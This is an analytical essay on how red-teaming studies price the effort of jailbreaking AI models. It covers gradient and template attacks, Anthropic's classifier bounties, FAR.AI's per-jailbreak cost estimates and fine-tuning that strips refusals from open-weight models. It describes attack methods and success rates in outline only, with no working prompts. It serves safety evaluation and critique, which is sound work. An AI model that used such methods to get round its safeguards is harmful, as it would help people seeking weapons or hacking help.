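All three attacks had a 100% success rate on the untrained Tulu 3, but the gradient attack needed 6.4 times as much computing power as the template attack to reach 50%. Tulu 3 was hardest to break after the first stage of training, and later stages undid part of that gain. At that first stage, neither the gradient attack nor the refinement attack reached 50%, but the refinement attack increased risk seven times as much per operation as the gradient attack did. After extra safety training, Qwen3 took somewhat more computing power to break with two of the attacks but was much easier to break with the gradient attack.

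The gradient attack needed 20 times as much computing against the larger Qwen2.5 model as against the smaller one, while the template attack needed only 2.8 times as much. Part of this difference comes from counting the judge's computing. The smaller model uses at most about 0.3 trillion operations to write an answer, so even ten answers would account for only 3 of the 8.2 trillion in the table. The rest must come from the judge, whose computing doesn't grow with the size of the target. An attacker might read the answers instead of using a judge.

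The absolute totals in the table also need caution, because the input lengths the researchers give for their judge imply that a single verdict takes around 30 trillion operations, which is more than several of those totals.

For the Qwen3 model with extra safety training, the computing needed to reach 50% success with the template attack also varied roughly fivefold by type of harm, with harassment and bullying at one end and cybercrime at the other. An average across categories could therefore hide that attacks for one particular harm need little computing. But this spread comes from one small model and one type of attack, and may be quite different for other models and attacks.

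Large ratios can still make little practical difference. Running the gradient attack on 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor, or about one to three minutes per request. The other two attacks took about 9 to 18 seconds per request. A three-minute wait would deter few attackers. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that defenders could aim to make attacks require too much computing power to be worthwhile, but none of the models they tested comes close to that. They didn't test the largest commercial models, or attacks designed around a particular defence.

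### A discount too small to notice

Reporting one number is simpler than reporting a curve. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, propose a success rate with a penalty for repeated queries. Each request gets the score

*S* − *c*(*K*/*N*)²,

where *S* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, *K* is the number of queries after the first, and *N* is the maximum number of extra queries. Negative scores count as zero. The researchers set *c* to 0.2 and average the scores over all requests.

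A success on the first query (*K* = 0) scores 1, and one that uses the whole budget of extra queries (*K* = *N*) scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Using half the budget lowers the score by only 0.05, and using a tenth lowers it by 0.002. With a budget of 250 extra queries, the attacker can therefore make about 250 times as many queries and lose only a fifth of the score.

An attack that always uses 250 queries and succeeds on 60% of requests would score about 48%, slightly more than an attack that uses one query and succeeds on 47%. But the first attack would need about 417 queries per success, including those spent on failures, while the second would need about two.

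The researchers also appear to set *N* separately for each attack, which makes comparisons harder. Their refinement attack had a limit of 20 queries, and its success rate on the Zephyr model fell from 60% to 48%, the full one-fifth penalty. Their gradient attack had a limit of 250 steps, and its rate on the same model fell from 53% to 45.07%, a penalty of about 15%. The gradient attack lost a smaller share of its score, even though the size of its penalty suggests that successful attempts typically used most of the 250 steps.

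Menon and Cheng penalise queries mainly because each one gives the company running the model another chance to notice the attack. This is a good reason to count queries separately from computing power, since an attacker can run a helper model on their own hardware without the company seeing it. But the risk of detection would justify a much steeper penalty for long attacks than theirs. If each query carried an independent 1% risk of detection, an attacker would get through 20 queries unnoticed 82% of the time and through 250 only 8% of the time. They recommend publishing the ordinary success rate beside the discounted one, which lets readers see how much difference the penalty made, but the number of queries behind each success would be more useful than either rate.

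### The work that computers don't do

In *Risk Under Pressure*, the template attack needed the fewest operations to reach 50% success on every model where the researchers compared all three attacks. Its prompts came from work that Wei and colleagues published in 2023, and the operation count leaves out all the effort people put into devising, writing and testing them. The gradient attack has a much higher count partly because a computer does the searching, and those operations are included.

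The expert in the opening section's example spent two weeks and 401 attempts finding a prompt that worked. On a model with 8 billion parameters, a 250-token answer takes about 4 trillion operations, so 401 answers would take about 1,600 trillion. That is only about three times the average computing per request that the gradient attack used to reach 50% success on the fully trained Tulu 3. The computing total would be the same if the expert had typed the prompts in one afternoon, or if a beginner had found the same 401 prompts by luck. Any estimate of the value of the expert's skill and two weeks of work has to use hours and wages instead.

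## What it costs in hours and dollars to get past a safeguard

Researchers who measure human effort usually report it in hours or dollars. Either figure can leave out most of the effort if the counting starts late, for example after an expert has spent years learning how models fail or after a team has built the software that runs the attacks.

### Expert hours at the UK AI Security Institute

AISI's 40-fold difference, from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours, was between two models. Within a single model, the subject of the request can matter almost as much. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his AISI team's work, Davies describes a model that took the team about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Either time alone would give the wrong idea of the model's safeguards as a whole.

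The time also varies by company. The team needed about 30 minutes to get past the safeguards on some recent models and about 5 hours on others. An attacker who could use any of them would pick a 30-minute model, so the stronger safeguards only help if the less protected models can't do the same job.

Davies attributes the longer times mainly to companies' investment in protecting against particular kinds of request. Much of that investment has gone into preventing biological misuse. Greater capability alone doesn't seem to make models much more resistant. In data from a public attack competition, AISI found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack.

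These times came from specialists. Davies's team had spent two years attacking models from most of the leading companies, and had helped OpenAI and Anthropic find and fix weaknesses in their safeguards. They started each test with a stock of known attacks and a good sense of which new ones were worth trying. One person working full time for two years puts in roughly 4,000 hours. Only part of that counts toward any single jailbreak, since the same experience helps with every model the team attacks. A newcomer would start without that experience.

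Unlike smartcard evaluators, AISI doesn't adjust its times to show what an outsider would need, and Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric". The times are most useful for comparing models that the same team attacked in the same period.

### Thousands of hours against Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published much larger totals from tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are AI models that check prompts and answers against written rules and block any that break them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which 405 people, including academics, experienced red-teamers and motivated newcomers, were invited to attack a prototype. The top reward was $15,000 for a single jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each answer needed at least half the detail that a model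 without safeguards would give. About 183 people took part actively, and none found such a jailbreak.

Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They calculated this from usage logs and checked it against self-reported hours, which they warn could make the total too high. Anthropic paid out $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour. These figures come from attacks on a prototype that refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which made it too restrictive to release.

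Anthropic then opened a guarded model to the public for a week in February 2025. Its blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

The 3,700 hours are the total for all participants, and Anthropic doesn't say how long the winners spent. It does give two reasons why a real attack would be harder. An automatic grader quickly told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to test the answer by following it. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could normally investigate suspicious accounts and fix weaknesses as people found them.

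Later tests covered four versions of the classifiers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, call a jailbreak "high-risk" if it gets answers with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's on more than five of eight questions. In the table, a jailbreak is universal if it reaches that level on all eight.

| Version | Red-team queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks | Reported time to find |
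|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average (universal) |
| One check on the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours (universal) |
| Cheap check, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 hours on average (high-risk) |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 hours (high-risk) |

The 27-hour average covers only the four successes. Cunningham and colleagues don't give total hours for the earlier version, but they estimate 1,736 hours for the production version, or about 114 queries an hour. At that pace, 695,000 queries would take about 6,100 hours, or roughly 1,500 hours for each universal jailbreak, more than 50 times the reported average. The true number could be quite different if people worked faster or slower in the earlier test.

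Both numbers can be useful. A talented attacker with the right idea might need only 27 hours. Someone hiring attackers from the same crowd, without knowing who would succeed, would need to budget for closer to 1,500 hours.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the production version is the most robust, because red-teamers found only one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 queries, compared with about one in every 53,000 for the oldest version. This is weak evidence for a ranking, since one more find would have doubled the production version's rate. If the two versions were equally easy to break, a result at least this favourable to the production version would happen about 15% of the time.

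Anthropic also changed the rules for the last two versions. It replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants practice questions with marking guides. The extra help and money probably made those versions look easier to break than they would have under the old rules.

Automated search has since replaced some of this human time. Experts outside the reward programme used automated tools and substantial effort to find universal jailbreaks for the third version in the table. In an interview summarised in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, estimated that a determined expert needs weeks to break the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models. FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break an open-weight model.

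### FAR.AI's search for cheap jailbreaks

FAR.AI has also tried to put a price on jailbreaks. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, collected 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 candidate attacks. Software chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. In July 2026 the researchers published results for the flagship models of four companies.

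They tested the candidates on requests in five categories of harm: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and hacking. They first tried each candidate on eight requests per category. If it worked on at least half in a category, they tried it on 24 more in that category, and if it worked on half of those, on the full set of 72. They counted a candidate as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one category.

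| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random candidates | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert choices | Average cost per find in the random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | No finds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | No finds |

The expert had fewer candidates than the random search, so the raw counts understate how much experience helped. On Grok, 77% of the expert's choices were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini, the rates were 46% and 1.8%. Someone with the expert's judgement would need one or two tries on Grok, while someone choosing at random would need about 16.

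The published costs cover only the random search, so they overstate what an experienced attacker with the same tools would pay. The search may also have found more than was counted, because the automated graders missed about 24% of the successful answers in a sample checked by hand.

### What the $58 pays for

The $58 is what FAR.AI spent on the random search against Grok divided by the 63 jailbreaks the search found, so the whole search cost about $3,700. The same calculation for Gemini gives about $5,000 for 18 jailbreaks.

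A real attacker may need only one jailbreak and could stop there. This alone doesn't change the average cost of a find. If 63 of 1,000 candidates work and the attacker tries them in random order, the first success comes after about 16 candidates on average, which would cost about $58. But Timm and colleagues thought this figure was too simple, partly because many of the 63 might be minor variations on one idea. They built a second estimate for an attacker who wants a jailbreak for one particular kind of harm and stops at the first success:

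cost = price per prompt × prompts per candidate × candidates per success × near-duplicate factor.

The **price per prompt** is the amount of text the model processes and produces, multiplied by the rate the company charges. Timm and colleagues don't list the prices, but their totals give an upper limit. The random search sent at least 40 prompts for each of 1,000 candidates, so the $3,700 total for Grok comes to at most about 9 cents a prompt. The limit for Gemini is about 12.5 cents.

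The imagined attacker first screens each candidate on 8 requests and drops any that fail on more than half. The rest get a confirmation test of 103 requests, including the first 8. If 7% of candidates pass the screen, the attacker sends an average of 8 + 0.07 × 95, or about 15, prompts per candidate.

Without screening, the estimated cost of a chemical-weapons jailbreak rises from $102 to $719 on Grok and from $307 to about $3,300 on Gemini. Lengthening the screen from 8 requests to 30, however, roughly doubles the typical cost across the five kinds of harm for both models, because the attacker spends so much on candidates that don't work.

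The number 103 comes from a standard formula for sample sizes:

((1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.10)² ≈ 103.

A jailbreak that works exactly 75% of the time should pass by luck only 5% of the time, and one that works 85% of the time should pass 80% of the time. That requires a pass mark of about 85 out of 103. But the cost model uses a pass mark of 78, which a 75% jailbreak would reach about half the time. Timm and colleagues mark down middling success rates before this step, which cuts the chance to a little over a third, still far above 5%. Too many borderline jailbreaks therefore pass, which makes the estimated cost too low.

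**Candidates per success** is the number of candidates divided by the number expected to pass both tests. If 30 out of 1,000 would pass, the attacker has to test about 33 on average to find one.

Timm and colleagues measure how many techniques each pair of candidate jailbreaks shares, then multiply the estimated cost by a near-duplicate factor that is higher when the successful ones are more alike. If ten equally good jailbreaks work and every pair overlaps by 50%, the factor is (10 + 90 × 0.5)/10 = 5.5, so the estimated cost is 5.5 times what it would be if the ten had nothing in common.

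This correction is hard to justify for the attacker in the model. Someone drawing candidates at random from a pool is just as likely to draw one of ten similar successes as one of ten unrelated ones. Similarity matters much more to the company defending the AI model, which might be able to block all ten similar successes with one fix. It would also matter to an attacker using a different pool, which might not contain the idea those successes share.

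At 10 cents a prompt and 15 prompts per candidate, 33 candidates would cost $49.50, and a near-duplicate factor of 2 would raise the total to about $99. The published estimates for a first success follow.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | >$14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | >$14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
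| Claude Fable 5 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |

Grok's dollar estimates are all roughly two to three and a half times $58. The method also affects which kind of harm looks cheapest. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives an average of $24 per find for hacking on Grok, the lowest for any kind of harm, but in the table hacking is the most expensive of the four kinds for which the search found anything. The near-duplicate factor may explain much of this reversal. The order of the models is more stable. Grok was cheaper to break than Gemini under every setting Timm and colleagues tried, and the other two models never yielded a jailbreak.

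### The $14,200 floor

For the entries marked ">$14,200", the search found no universal jailbreak. One may still exist, but the result limits how common successes are likely to be. Under the statistical "rule of three", if none of *n* random tries succeeds, we can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*. With 1,000 candidates the limit is about 3 in 1,000, because a pool with that success rate would produce no successes in 1,000 tries only about 5% of the time.

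At a success rate of 3 in 1,000, an attacker would have to try about 333 candidates on average for one success. At 103 prompts each, that is about 34,000 prompts, so a total of $14,200 works out to about 41 cents a prompt. If Timm and colleagues based the calculation on all 1,500 candidates, it works out to about 28 cents.

Either price is much higher than the 9 cents or less that Grok's prompts cost. Yet Grok's biology entry has the same floor as every entry for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The formula includes each model's own price, so these floors should differ, and Timm and colleagues don't explain why they match. They may have used a common price for all the empty entries. With Grok's own price, its biology floor would be about $3,100 at most.

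The floor also stays at $14,200 whether or not the attacker screens candidates, although screening cut the other estimates by a factor of about 5 to 11. If almost every candidate fails the first 8 requests, the attacker rarely pays for all 103, and the formula would give a floor of about $1,100. That would still be well above the estimates for Grok and Gemini, but the gap between the strongest and weakest models would be much smaller than the "hundredfold" in FAR.AI's summary.

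Timm and colleagues say they are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. This claim is too strong even if the arithmetic is right, because $14,200 is a lower bound on the average cost, and some attackers will get lucky and spend less. At a success rate of 3 in 1,000, an attacker has about a 9% chance of succeeding within the first 33 candidates, which would cost a tenth as much.

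The floor also applies only to random draws from this pool of fixed attacks. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's answers, because they cost too much to run at this scale. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. Gleave's estimate that a determined expert would need weeks suggests that expert work could cost less than the supposed minimum, since two weeks at $100 an hour would come to $8,000.

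Red-teamers spent 1,736 hours on Anthropic's production classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. If people like them find such jailbreaks at a steady rate, the rule of three implies that they probably need at least 580 hours on average to find one, though a much better attacker could be far quicker.

There are no comparable prices yet for models released since FAR.AI's tests. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against chemical misuse at 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures can't be converted into the cost of a universal jailbreak, because an attack that works on one request may fail on most others.

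### What the price leaves out

Timm and colleagues say their estimates assume an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools. These include the collection of techniques, the software that combines them, hundreds of test requests and an automatic grading system. For attackers without these tools, they recommend using the figures to compare models, not as actual prices. The cost model also leaves out the time of the fifteen people named on the report.

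Suppose building the tools took 1,000 hours at $100 an hour. A lone attacker who started from nothing would pay $100,058 for the first jailbreak, which is $100,000 for the tools plus $58, FAR.AI's average search cost. If the tools leaked and 1,000 people used them, the cost per person would be $158. The $58 is a fair estimate of the search cost once the tools exist, but it includes very little of the discovery effort.

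The grading system would be particularly awkward for an attacker to reproduce. FAR.AI wrote its marking guides using answers from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model it had already jailbroken. Anyone who could repeat that step would already have a model that answers harmful requests, and might not need Grok unless its answers were better.

The model also leaves out the cost of getting caught. At 9 cents a prompt, $102 pays for more than 1,100 prompts about chemical weapons, and a company that monitors accounts could notice long before the last one. Getting caught may not add much to the bill at present. Gleave thinks account bans are a weak defence because people can buy new accounts cheaply from resellers.

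Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were detailed and relevant, but not whether they were accurate or gave anyone uplift. They cite recent evidence that the most capable models lose little quality when jailbroken. Even if that is true, the price doesn't include any of the completion effort.

### How $58 became the price of a nuclear bomb

FAR.AI's announcement claimed more than its technical report. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, $58 was enough to develop an attack that extracted harmful information from Grok "across every domain we tested". But a jailbreak had to work in only one domain to count towards the $58, and the search found no jailbreak that met the standard for biology. The announcement later notes that the dollar figures assume the use of FAR.AI's tools and aren't market prices.

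Three days later the number appeared in a headline on SecurityLab, a Russian security news site: *Инструкция по созданию ядерной бомбы за 58 долларов* ("Instructions for making a nuclear bomb for 58 dollars"; Antipov, 2026). The headline wrongly presents $58 as the price of the instructions. The article itself reports the results accurately, including that $58 was the approximate cost of finding one method of getting past Grok's safeguards.

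FAR.AI's test doesn't show that anyone obtained working instructions for a nuclear bomb. The $58 figure is an average across all kinds of harm, and the estimate for a first radiological or nuclear jailbreak on Grok is $136. That category also covers subjects such as reactor accidents and radioactive sources, and only six of its 36 technical requests are specifically about nuclear weapon systems. A jailbreak needed 54 successes out of 72 to count as universal, so it could fail all six weapons requests and still qualify.

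An answer needed only half of the harmful points on its marking guide to count as successful, and nobody checked whether those points were correct. The headline also leaves out the materials, equipment and skilled work that a bomb would require. The summary of Gleave's interview in The Cognitive Revolution describes the cost much more carefully, as "under $300 in API credits per jailbreak found".

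## When testers try less hard than an attacker would

The "nuclear bomb for $58" headline made misuse look far too easy, but safety tests can make it look harder than it is, because a test is itself an attack with limited time, techniques and computing power.

The results of tests of a model's abilities also depend on how hard the testers try. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, through prompting, tools, extra training or more computing power. If testers do too little of it, the model looks less capable than it is, and so less useful to an attacker.

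### Old attacks on new defences

An easy way to test a defence is to run a collection of known jailbreaks against it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes this as common practice and notes that the prompts in these collections worked on earlier models when researchers first published them. Later testing found that attacks tailored to a defence could get past it even when it had looked strong against a fixed collection.

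Testing a defence against a fixed collection of prompts mainly measures whether attackers can reuse existing prompts. If the defence blocks all 1,000 prompts in a collection, people who copy from that collection will fail. This is useful to know because some attackers will only copy. But the testers have put no effort into finding new attacks, so they can't tell whether an expert with two weeks to study the defence would get through.

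*The Attacker Moves Second* recommends including human attackers in any comprehensive test, because people regularly invent new jailbreaks. Human attackers make testing slower and harder to repeat. With a fixed collection of questions, every model gets the same test, but human attackers improve with practice and may find the tenth model easier than the first for that reason alone. Developers can reasonably use both kinds of test, as long as they don't present results from the fixed collection as evidence of what determined attackers could do.

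### Retraining open-weight models

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it as well as prompt it. Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, can stop a model from refusing harmful requests. By 2023 researchers were reporting that they could do this for a few hundred dollars. Such prices usually covered rented computing power but not the work of collecting examples, the researchers' expertise or any failed runs.

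The hidden effort matters less once someone shares the modified model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards but can download a model that someone else has already retrained. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that thousands of open-weight text models have been fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards.

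Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive retraining, but the results depend heavily on who tests them. Casper and colleagues found that papers proposing a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best ones last only several hundred steps, or small updates to the model. A step usually covers between several and a few dozen examples, so the difference in units alone doesn't settle which results are right.

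In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. They ran 40 trials of each kind on each model, varying the settings, for a total of 360 trials per model. Every model had at least one serious failure, with a harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. A tester who ran one attack with one setting could easily have missed these failures.

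Hossain and colleagues counted only attacks that lowered a model's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test by at most 10%. Without this rule, the search would also have selected models that agreed to everything but were too damaged to be much help. Testers who try harder can therefore exaggerate the danger if they check only whether the model complies.

### Models that never learned the subject

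Fine-tuning works quickly partly because the model already has the knowledge and only needs to stop refusing. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the knowledge out by filtering text related to biological threats from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models, which they trained from scratch. They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on about 305 million tokens of scientific text on the missing subjects. The models substantially resisted the attack for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as earlier defences had lasted.

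Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. If each rents for $3 an hour, the run costs about $100, less than the 2023 price for removing refusals. O'Brien and colleagues say that this is "not a very large amount" of fine-tuning, and that anyone who can run 100 steps could run a few thousand more at little extra cost. The attack used less than a thousandth as much text as the models' original training.

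The data is probably the expensive part. The researchers used an existing collection, whose makers had spent over $200,000 on it and related datasets and tests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and significant expert help to assemble something similar. If the data cost $30,000, the $100 of computing would be about 0.3% of the total. But nobody knows how good the data has to be, so this estimate could be far too high or too low.

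*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) compared protein models trained with and without certain data, scoring each by the correlation between its predictions and laboratory measurements. On viral proteins, the filtered model scored 0.116 lower. After the researchers fine-tuned both models on a mixture of viral and non-viral measurements, the filtered model was still 0.063 behind. When they retrained the filtered model on the withheld data, no measurable gap remained. Protein models are very different from chatbots, but the result suggests that a filter's strength depends on whether attackers can obtain the data it removed.

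Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could answer questions when given the relevant passage. Adding a second defence helped, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. This may matter less than it seems, because a person who has found the right passage can also read it without a model. It is still unclear how much a model helps someone who has the text but can't understand it.

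### When the developer plays the attacker

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a well-funded group could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a seven-figure computing budget, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They retrained gpt-oss using OpenAI's own best methods.

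On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored about 0% because it refused to answer. After retraining, it beat the human experts' score of about 20%. Testing only the released version would have measured mostly its willingness to help rather than its knowledge.

The retrained model still did worse than OpenAI's o3 on most of the biology tests. Retraining made little difference in hacking, and no version got through any of the five simulated networks without hints. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the retrained model fell short of the company's "High" risk threshold in both areas. For biology, that threshold means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

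Even this test may have been too weak. Wallace and colleagues say their training data was fairly small and patchy, their tools were simple, and they didn't restore the text OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also didn't retrain the rival open-weight models they used for comparison, but this raises the estimate of marginal risk instead of lowering it, because it makes the rivals look weaker and gpt-oss look like a bigger addition to what attackers already had.

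The three price tags cover very different things.

| Cost | Removing refusals, 2023 | Attacking filtered models | Retraining gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | A few hundred dollars | 17 hours on two processors | Seven-figure budget assumed |
| Data | Usually left out | Left out, possibly tens of thousands of dollars | Public, internal and synthetic data, with gaps |
| Expertise | Usually left out | Left out | Skilled attacker assumed |
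| Failed runs | Usually left out | Earlier tuning left out | Allowed for in the assumed budget |

Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model besides OpenAI's whose developer had reported this kind of test before release.

### Stopping a model before it finishes

Testers also have to decide how long a model may work on each task, usually by capping the tokens it can use for reading, reasoning and operating tools. A low cap is like giving a human expert ten minutes for a job that takes a day.

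In March 2026 AISI and the company Irregular reported that typical token caps had become too low for hacking tests. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

Under this pattern, high success rates take many tokens to reach. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. Its success rate would rise by about 5.4 percentage points each time the tokens doubled, so reaching 50% would take about 660 million tokens.

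An attacker could also divide 50 million tokens into 25 short attempts. If each had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 72% of the time, compared with 30% for one long attempt. But as with repeated jailbreak attempts, retries don't help on tasks that the model has no chance of solving within 2 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model succeeded on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, with less than 30 million tokens. Testers who capped each attempt at 10 million tokens would have recorded a failure for every model, probably no matter how many times they tried.

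The cap also affects estimates of how fast models are improving. AISI measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete 80% of the time, based on how long a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* used a cap of 2.5 million tokens, which AISI acknowledges "understates what frontier models can do". It kept the cap low to compare models over time, and because without it the newest models succeeded too often for the tasks to measure their limits.

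The estimated time horizon of the best models rose from about 2 hours to 14 when they could use 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper with the higher limit, enough to shorten a doubling time of 4 months to 2.5. The 14-hour estimate is less certain than the direction of the change, because the longest task AISI described in the suite takes an expert 12 hours.

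More tokens help with some tasks more than others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found that all ten models they examined were still improving on a set of 71 hacking tasks at the 50-million-token cap. They also compared typical token budgets with larger ones in other fields.

| Subject | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
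|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Difficult academic questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| Health questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains have different explanations. In health, extra tokens had almost no effect, even though the budget rose more than 600-fold. The software engineering budget less than doubled, and testers in that field already allow a lot of tokens. The mathematics result comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

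Some features of these tests make models look better than they would in practice. In some tests, including the hacking ones, McFadyen and colleagues told the models whether their answers were correct. On the academic questions, repeated answers added 25.2 percentage points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. The feedback is less artificial in the hacking tests, because a hacker can often see whether an attack has worked. But The Last Ones is an undefended network where the attacker starts with access, so it isn't a complete test of a real attack, even with a generous token budget.

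### What a failed attack can prove

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that a safeguard has a serious weakness. A short test would find such a weakness 10% of the time, and a thorough test 90%. If the test finds nothing, the chance of a weakness falls to only 47% after the short test, but to 9% after the thorough one. Either tester could truthfully write "we found no serious weakness", and a reader who didn't know how hard they had tried couldn't tell which estimate applied.

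A negative result therefore shows only that the testers didn't break the model with the effort they made, and it is uninformative unless they state that effort. FAR.AI's statistical floors for unbroken models are one attempt to state it, although they apply only to its own pool of attacks.

Testers can't solve the problem by trying harder until they succeed. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. With unlimited effort, every open-weight model would fail, and the test would no longer help anyone choose between them.

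Testers can reasonably stop when extra effort no longer changes the result. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether more computing power still lets a model complete harder tasks. This would work well for the health questions, where performance levelled off early. It doesn't yet give a stopping point for the hacking tasks, where performance was still rising at the highest budget in the comparison.

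Testers could also look for the budget with the lowest cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. AISI found that this cost first falls as the budget grows, because very short attempts rarely succeed, and later rises because attempts that will fail anyway run longer. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a reasonable guess at where a criminal with many possible targets would stop. A government that wants to get into one particular network might spend much more.

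The price of alternatives can also limit how much a tester needs to spend. If an attacker could get the same help from another model for $5,000, they would have little reason to spend $10,000 breaking this one, so a tester measuring what this model adds to the danger could stop at $5,000. But this reasoning can go wrong if every developer uses it. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could raise risk to a high level even if each one adds only a little.

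Cost is a weak excuse for a low token cap. An average run at AISI's 50-million-token limit cost about $10, so five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model, which is very little for a large developer. Expert time and specialist data are much more expensive, and a small developer could reasonably say it can't afford a test like OpenAI's. Testers who only want to measure ability can save some of the expert time by switching safeguards off. AISI did this for *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which reports that both models beat AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run.

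How hard testers should try also depends on whether the developer can fix a mistake. The developer of a hosted model often can, but attackers using an open-weight model set their own token budget and can keep trying for years. This concern no longer applies only to weak models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) draws on a joint British and American assessment of the open-weight model Kimi K3 and concludes that a small set of closed models are no longer the only ones capable of autonomous attacks against weakly defended company networks.

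Open-weight developers have the strongest reason to test against well-funded attackers, including future ones. If the price of computing halves every 18 months, a retraining run that costs $1 million on release day will cost $250,000 three years later, and the original weights will still be in circulation.

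## What laboratory trials show about the work after the answer

A test with safeguards off and a generous token budget can show what a model is able to tell people, but not what they could do with the answer. The work that remains after the model answers is the completion effort. Biology has the best measurements of it, because researchers have put novices in real laboratories, with and without AI, and counted how many succeeded.

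### Skills that are hard to write down

Laboratory work depends partly on tacit knowledge, or know-how that is hard to put into words. A beginner can read in a protocol that cells must be kept healthy, but still has to learn what healthy cells look like.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak distinguish several kinds of tacit knowledge: muscle memory, expert judgement that someone could write down but usually hasn't, and practices that a team develops together. They also estimate how long different skills take to learn, drawing on the laboratory experience of scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

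| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as measuring small volumes of liquid | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Following a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
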